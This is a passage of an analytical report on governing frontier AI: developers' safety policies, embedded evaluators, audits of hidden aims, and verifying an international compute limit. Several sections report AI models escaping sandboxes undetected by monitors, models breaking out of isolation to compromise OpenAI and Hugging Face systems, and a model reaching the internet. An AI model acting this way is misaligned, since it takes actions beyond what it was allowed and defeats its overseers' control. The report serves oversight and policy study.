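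An independent verifier would repeat the analyses in a secure enclave, hardware that keeps the weights secret even from the person running the computation. The computing budget would be fixed in advance, perhaps at one day on one H100 chip. So would the pass marks, which the developer could not negotiate down. The probe, for example, would need to score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

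The pass marks improve on Article 55, which sets none, but the pilot accepts only claims that the verifier can decide from a set of test cases. This works for refusals, which behavioural tests can already measure, and the internal evidence would also explain why the model refuses. The verifier could not decide a claim about a naturally occurring hidden aim, because nobody has a set of models known to have one.

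Researchers can partly test whether audits detect hidden aims by planting one themselves. In a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, auditing teams tried to discover an objective that other researchers had trained into a model. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did much better than one without access to the training data. An aim that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.

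Model size is another obstacle. Verifiers could run probes and some patching on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters today, but hosting a model with more than 400 billion in current enclaves would be prohibitively expensive. On the readiness scale, internal evidence for narrow claims about mid-sized models is near-term, while an audit that could rule out a hidden aim in a frontier model still requires R&D. Companies may also learn to train models that pass the probes without being any safer. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the pilot could fail, and think governments should then demand less ambitious claims from developers.

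### Claims that behavioural tests can support

Many useful rules do not depend on a model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are often adequate for checking bias, robustness and narrow limits on what a model does. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, similarly finds that some assurance methods are ready for narrower uses of AI, while those for large language models are at an early stage.

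Suppose a law required a model to refuse at least 99.9% of requests for help with a certain weapon. Testers send it 3,000 varied requests and it refuses them all. A model that failed one request in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of refusing all 3,000 (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the model meets the standard. But their result applies only to requests like the ones they sent, and somebody who wants the weapon will search for unusual wording that the model doesn't refuse.

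Behavioural tests can also indirectly support a claim about hidden aims. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* assumes that a model cannot successfully pursue a hidden aim unless it understands its situation and can get round oversight. A model that fails tests of both abilities is therefore very unlikely to succeed in real use, whatever that aim is. The paper made this case for the Gemini models of its time. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and a model that considers in 96% of runs whether it is being tested may already partly understand its situation.

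A developer can also assume its model will try to get past the safeguards around it, and test whether they would hold. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its own safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

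A regulator could set a limit on undetected escapes and have testers measure them. Because the testers tell the model to attack, the result depends less on the model's aims than the result of an ordinary test, although a model could still hold back on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu reply that whether safeguards work is a separate question from what the model aims to do, and that laws often concern the model itself. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risk as well as assess it, and a safeguard that demonstrably contains a model reduces risk even if the model's aims remain unknown.

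### America's pre-release checks

The United States began intervening in model releases before publishing a standard for models to meet. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

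Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the administration's framework as a licensing system in practice. Critics object that the administration introduced it before anyone had agreed on a test. Unlike carmakers in the 1970s, AI companies have no published limit to aim for. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot judge whether its tests could justify blocking a model.

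A government that believes a model is dangerous can't always wait for a standard, and the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, which would be worth it to prevent a disaster. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell what danger the government saw in June or what had changed by July.

Thirty days is long enough to look for many dangerous abilities, but some behaviour appears only during extended use. Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before using it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute still considers pre-release tests necessary, but would rely mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

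Shortly before the executive order, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) went further in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, arguing that no test can anticipate every task, tool and setting that a model will encounter. He would keep tests as a baseline but regulate mainly through continuous assessment of real use and liability for harm. Stoica chairs Arena, a company that compares AI models, so he may gain from this approach. It suits harms that a court can remedy afterwards, but it is a poor fit for the catastrophes that Article 55 and SB 53 are meant to prevent, because nobody could pay compensation for a pandemic.

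The British government has begun with the technical work. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out a plan to develop testing and security practices with AI companies, which could later inform formal standards. Companies would know what the tests are, but AISI is not seeking to make the practices mandatory, so a company that did badly could still release its model.

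## Developers' commitments to safeguards not yet built

AI companies began writing their own safety rules before the EU or California had binding rules for frontier models. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. The companies were planning for dangers that had not yet appeared, and many of the safeguards they planned to use did not exist yet.

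Developers have used if-then commitments to deal with safeguards that have not yet been built. A developer names a level of danger and promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches it. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same approach and adds that companies should be prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share.

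An if-then commitment lets a developer keep working while its engineers build the safeguard, but it delays the developer if the dangerous ability arrives first. If the safeguard takes 24 months to build and a model reaches the danger level after 18, the developer has to stop for six months. A rival that is three months behind and has made no such commitment can release an equally dangerous model in month 21, while the first developer is still waiting.

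An AI developer's commitment to a safeguard not yet built is like a technology-forcing rule that the company imposes on itself. The company can relax the commitment by rewriting its own policy, whereas American carmakers had to persuade the EPA or Congress to relax exhaust limits.

### Promises about undefined safeguards

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its 2023 policy described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

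Anthropic promised, in effect, not to proceed without safeguards that it had not yet described. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original commitment as one not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had also promised to "define ASL-N+1 evaluations by the time we develop ASL-N models", so it would have to write the tests for ASL-4 before it built a model that needed ASL-3.

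The approach worked for ASL-3. Anthropic developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy motivated its staff to build these safeguards.

It also kept changing the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons.

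| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far enough from the danger level | The most accurate tests changed too often |
| October 2024 | Allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
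| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Misuse was more likely to come from users who bypass the safeguards than from theft by staff |
| February 2026 | Stopped promising to meet the higher levels regardless of what rivals do | One company could not meet them alone, and pausing alone might not make the world safer |

Each reason is plausible, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic dropped the promise about the next level's tests two months before it activated ASL-3, roughly when those tests would have been due. (The same revision added new danger thresholds above ASL-3.) It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it began applying the standard. Engineers may discover that a safeguard was badly specified only when they try to build it, but outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a company lowering a standard it can't meet.

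### The 2026 revision

Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it lacked the required safeguards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 version the most significant update so far. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding safeguards are now mostly recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

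Anthropic's explanation is partly that the danger levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and uncertain results made a weak case for action.

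Anthropic also says that the highest safeguards may be impossible for one company. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

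The old policy, however, required Anthropic to stop if the safeguards did not exist. Anthropic removed that requirement before it had to act on it. By its own account, the company had known from the start that it probably could not meet some later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would help by then. In 2026 it concluded that governments had moved too slowly.

Anthropic replies that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The company had also always reserved the right to revise its policy. Its argument is reasonable if rivals are close behind and would not respond to a pause. But in a competitive market, a company could use the same argument to get out of almost any expensive promise. Outsiders should therefore put little weight on a voluntary promise to stop, at least where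 the missing safeguard needs help from governments or competitors.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic develops a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

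Neither promise applies when even one rival without strong measures is close behind, which may well be the usual situation. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong measures. The chance that all five have them is about 33% (0.8^5). Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for safeguards it still has to invent. It calls these goals public targets, not hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways past its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had only "moderate confidence" of success because this was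 a research problem. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of bounties.

A target can therefore speed up work on a control that doesn't exist yet, even if the company faces no consequences for missing the target. Still, Anthropic chose a goal it already had a technical approach for in mind, and it judged the result itself.

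### Recognising the danger level

Under Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

In Anthropic's example of normal progress, developers use three times as much compute in a year and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The rate has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

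The second comparison matters if other sources of progress slow down. Suppose people alone could now achieve only a threefold gain in a year, and AI raises that to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, but progress is no faster than it used to be, so the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026, reasoning that such a trend would probably continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

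METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The classification has consequences. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, and the company's own officers and governing bodies make both judgements. (The trust that elects most of its board can also request a review.)

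In November 2026, just before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Activating a safeguard does not address that criticism, because an if-then commitment lets a company keep approaching a danger as long as the safeguard is ready.

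### OpenAI's framework and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two danger levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

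On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Later that month OpenAI proposed safety cases as a new kind of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have long relied on them. To show that a model in training can't reach the internet, an engineer might argue that the network has no outside connection, that the model can't obtain passwords for other machines, and that monitors would notice an attempt. Each claim needs its own test results, so a reviewer can look for the weakest one.

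OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability, which makes a model's safety harder to argue for than an aircraft's. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release.

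OpenAI and Anthropic now both expect a developer to make a convincing argument when the danger is close, rather than relying mainly on a list of safeguards drawn up years in advance. This avoids committing engineers to the wrong control, but somebody has to decide what counts as convincing, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk reports, and its board and trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous.

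OpenAI and Anthropic also keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code for general-purpose models. Its *Preparedness Framework* still contains internal practices that go beyond the law. This arrangement lets a company weaken a purely voluntary promise without changing the framework that regulators expect it to publish.

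### Eleven days without frontier training

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI had already had a more serious failure that summer. As its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts, during cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened isolation, network access and permissions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of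 its framework.

In August OpenAI also adopted a stricter if-then rule (Fortune, 2026). Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test. An inspector with the logs could check whether they had done so, which would be much easier than deciding whether a company had "sufficiently" reduced a risk. However, a model could keep running for an hour after the first detection.

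The research model reached the internet about a month after the August measures, so they evidently had not closed every route out. This time OpenAI rebuilt the containment before work resumed. It now runs frontier training with no live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment for gaps. It also has a halt system, Control Room, as a backup.

The eleven-day pause was long enough because engineers knew what to build. Developers can already cut a computer off from the internet, though this may slow some research. A pause to find a reliable test for hidden aims would have no predictable end. Such pauses are therefore most useful when a control has failed and the company knows how to repair it. OpenAI also decided for itself when the repair was good enough.

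### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders had little control over what they could publish about unreleased models in early 2026. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR then needed the developers' approval to disclose confidential information.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI announced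 its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Access | Control over what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
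| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The same |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks to review internal alignment tests | The same |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models | The same, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

A company can redact much of an assessment even when it has no veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore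 know how far they have to rely on METR's judgement, but they can't check that judgement against the redacted evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, a month before METR's team started. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the hardest to answer because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal powers and can only publish what it finds. Anthropic's policy addresses part of the problem by barring reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone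 there.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he would give outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company's programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an assessment.

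Apollo's project shows why the scope matters. Apollo is assessing whether training gave models a reason to subvert human control, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether any model has attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The answers would fit well into a safety case, and they depend on one another. For example, if monitors can't detect the reasoning, finding no attempts in internal use is weak evidence that no model has tried.

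Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The paper calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

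Apollo has already had reason to use that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave the team unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. A report without a definite finding would still be informative if it explained which missing access prevented one.

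### Safety talks between competitors

If one company would lose too much by pausing alone, several could agree to pause together. US antitrust law makes this risky because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Customers could argue that an agreement to delay better AI models leaves them paying for worse ones.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone would normally be weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can hold the same opinion without coordinating. The suit may still make company lawyers more cautious about private talks.

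Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one, and OpenAI has since promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of talks. Companies can probably share a method for testing containment with little legal risk, while an agreement on how fast to train new models would directly restrict competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that democratic governments should help industry govern the pace of development, which would give companies a firmer basis for coordination than a private agreement.

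Exempting safety agreements from antitrust law altogether would also be risky, because AI companies could agree to hold back a costly safeguard, as American carmakers allegedly did with exhaust controls in the 1960s, and then tell regulators that it was not feasible. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could allow companies to share test methods and incident reports while still forbidding agreements to withhold a safeguard.

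Anthropic's conditional promises avoid some of the legal difficulty, because the company can decide on its own to delay after seeing what its competitors have done. But it needs strong evidence about their safeguards, and they are unlikely to hand over their internal records. METR now has staff or assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could publish a judgement on each company's safeguards without passing one company's secrets to the other. Each company would have to let METR publish enough for the other to rely on.

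## Verifying an international limit on AI development

Like two rival companies, two governments that agreed to limit AI development would each want proof that the other was keeping its promise, without revealing their own models, code or data. A company can invite evaluators into its offices, but a government would have to admit a rival's inspectors to data centres that may also serve its military or intelligence services.

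No international agreement limits AI development, though more people were asking for one in 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed checks that a slowdown was happening, with the same rules for everyone.

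Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. Each would have to find the other's chips, measure what the chips were doing, and check claims about the results without learning any secrets.

### Four ways to cheat

Governments would probably begin by declaring their large data centres and what they used them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task of checking those declarations into four parts, each of which blocks a different way to cheat.

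| What a government must check | How a rival might cheat |
|---|---|
| The declared work is what the chips really did | Train one model and describe another |
| The declared work obeys the rules | Declare a forbidden run openly and hope that nobody notices |
| Known data centres did nothing else | Use spare chips for an undeclared run |
| There are no hidden data centres | Build one in secret |

A cheat needs only one method that works. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre and have an 80% chance of avoiding detection. Raising the detection rate for the other three kinds to 99% would not change that.

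Hidden data centres seem to be the weakest point in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that most concentrate on controlling data centres that inspectors already know about. The others get harder to find as the limit falls, because inspectors then have to look for smaller data centres, which look much like any other building. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large ones, so a government could find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands of the rest, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

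Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A country could therefore break the limit within a year in a single building that satellites might miss.

It could also divide the work among several smaller buildings. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this would work for the largest models.

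New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few factories could count each new chip and track it to a declared data centre. If they did this well, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

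### Which mechanisms are ready

Much of the information about readiness comes from Ansari's April 2026 hardware survey. Ansari collected the hardware mechanisms proposed in the literature since 2022 and merged those that overlapped, which left 20: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated the most advanced version of each mechanism described in published work, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The survey also compares how well the mechanisms would suit domestic law, a deal between two countries, a treaty among many, and industry self-regulation.

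| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | Needs many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Cloud companies' records | Currently deployable | Omit chips that a company or government runs itself |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from a climate simulation |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Misses chips that nobody declared |
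| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Nobody has proved that existing methods are secure |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D | Governments won't want a rival to hold the switch |
| Joint approval of each training run | Speculative | No prototype or agreed procedure |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. Existing tools suit a regulator who can order a domestic cloud company to hand over records and fine it for lying. Inspections are an exception, since they are ready and would be central to a treaty, but an inspector can't tell by looking at chips whether they are running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

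Ansari worked from published sources, so the survey could not cover secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies, and some mechanisms may be closer to use than the survey suggests.

### How a chip could count its own work

On-chip metering would give a treaty body a total of the operations each chip performs. One design, by James Petrie, works like a prepaid electricity meter. The treaty body issues a cryptographically signed licence for a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence contains a random number the chip has just generated, so that nobody can reuse an old licence. A counter then falls as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip stops working properly until a new licence arrives.

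At 40% of its capacity, an H100 performs about 10^21 operations in a month. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need a monthly allowance of 10^26 operations, which equals the hypothetical limit on a single run. But the same allowance could cover one illegal run, a hundred legal ones or a month of answering customers' queries. A meter measures how much computing the chips did, so inspectors would need another control to find out what it was for.

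Petrie's design, one of three that engineers have proposed for a meter, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so a cheat would have to defeat many of them. Each block would be exposed to attack, though, and Ansari thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block may be barely enough once engineers add protection against someone measuring the chip's power use or disturbing its voltage.

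A second processor, called a guarantee processor, could instead monitor the AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure. The British government's research agency ARIA commissioned a series of reports on this design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect its main advantages to be in international agreements. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who got through it would defeat the whole system. Published work doesn't show how much the processor would slow the chip down.

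Adapting the counters that chips already have would be the cheapest approach, but these counters are also the easiest to tamper with. Ansari suggests using them for domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and using guarantee processors for treaties.

### How a developer could prove what it trained

Proof of training would connect the counted work to a particular model. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which software built into the chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The software would reduce each snapshot to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot, and send the hash to a server that the inspectors trust.

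Afterwards the developer would provide a transcript containing the snapshots, the training data and the code. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and check whether their hashes matched the transcript. They would also repeat parts of the training, starting from one snapshot and applying the recorded data to see whether they arrived at the next.

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a sample. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them to hide forbidden work. Inspectors who repeated 60 segments at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment. If the developer had falsified only five, the chance would be about 27%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch the large violations that a compute limit is meant to prevent, but it would often miss small ones.

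Repeating even a 6% sample of a 10^26 FLOP run would keep 1,000 H100s busy for nearly six months. Both governments would also have to trust those chips, which would process the developer's secrets. A dishonest developer might design code or data that passed the repeat test while hiding something else. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation followed certain rules and reveals nothing else about it, would avoid the repetition. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue for using such proofs, but they acknowledge that recent reviews consider them impractical for the largest models.

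### Who would hold the off-switch?

A hardware off-switch would enforce the limit instead of just revealing a violation. In Petrie's design, the meter does this by stopping the chip when its licence runs out. A gentler version would slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed. Intel has used a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but that system did not have to withstand a hostile government with its own laboratories.

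The political objection is at least as serious. If American companies designed the switches, and the US government issued the licences, the US could shut down another country's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Petrie and his colleagues would require approval from all or most of a group of governments. That creates further problems, such as what happens to a hospital's AI system if one government stops responding.

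### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed existing research, interviewed 18 experts and proposed combining six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle cover all four ways to cheat.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records what it does | A manufacturer could add a back door |
| Network taps | A device copies the data that passes between chips | Nobody can yet reliably check the data against the declared work |
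| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with declared activity | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Loyal or frightened staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Each government uses its own spies and intercepts | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

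The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. If a government secretly ordered a chip factory to install a back door, the chips' own records would be worthless, but a network tap from another manufacturer could still show that the data passing between the chips did not match the declared work. If programmers disguised the data, power sensors might show that the chips were drawing more power than the declared work required. Many engineers would probably also know about the scheme, and any of them might reveal it.

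If each of the six verification layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it about 98% of the time. However, a hidden data centre has no network taps or sensors, and its chips may predate any security features, so detecting it would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. At the same odds, these three layers would detect it about 88% of the time, and probably less in practice, because a government that kept its staff loyal would weaken all three at once.

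Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Taps and sensors that inspectors trust could also be used for industrial espionage. The main protection is confidential computing, in which a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved and releases only the agreed answer, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. According to Ansari, it did not yet work for jobs that use several AI chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

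### Turning a political goal into a checkable rule

Inspectors can verify only what they can measure, so Baker and colleagues try to express political goals as rules about models, data and code. For example, the goal "test dangerous models" could become a requirement to run certain tests each time training compute doubles. A promise to halt development could become a ban on producing any model that scores higher than the current one.

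Translating the rule into a compute limit can lose its purpose, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may be dangerous and one trained with more may be harmless. Governments may have to choose a cautious limit and revise it as they learn more. Baker and colleagues add that no fixed amount of compute can stay out of reach forever, since chips and training methods keep improving. They think verification can mainly give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before their abilities spread.

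A recent promise shows how hard it can be to turn a political commitment into something a technical test can verify. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. The promise concerns what an officer does, so no test of a model could verify it. An officer who approved every target the AI suggested would still satisfy the wording.

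### Metering may arrive too late

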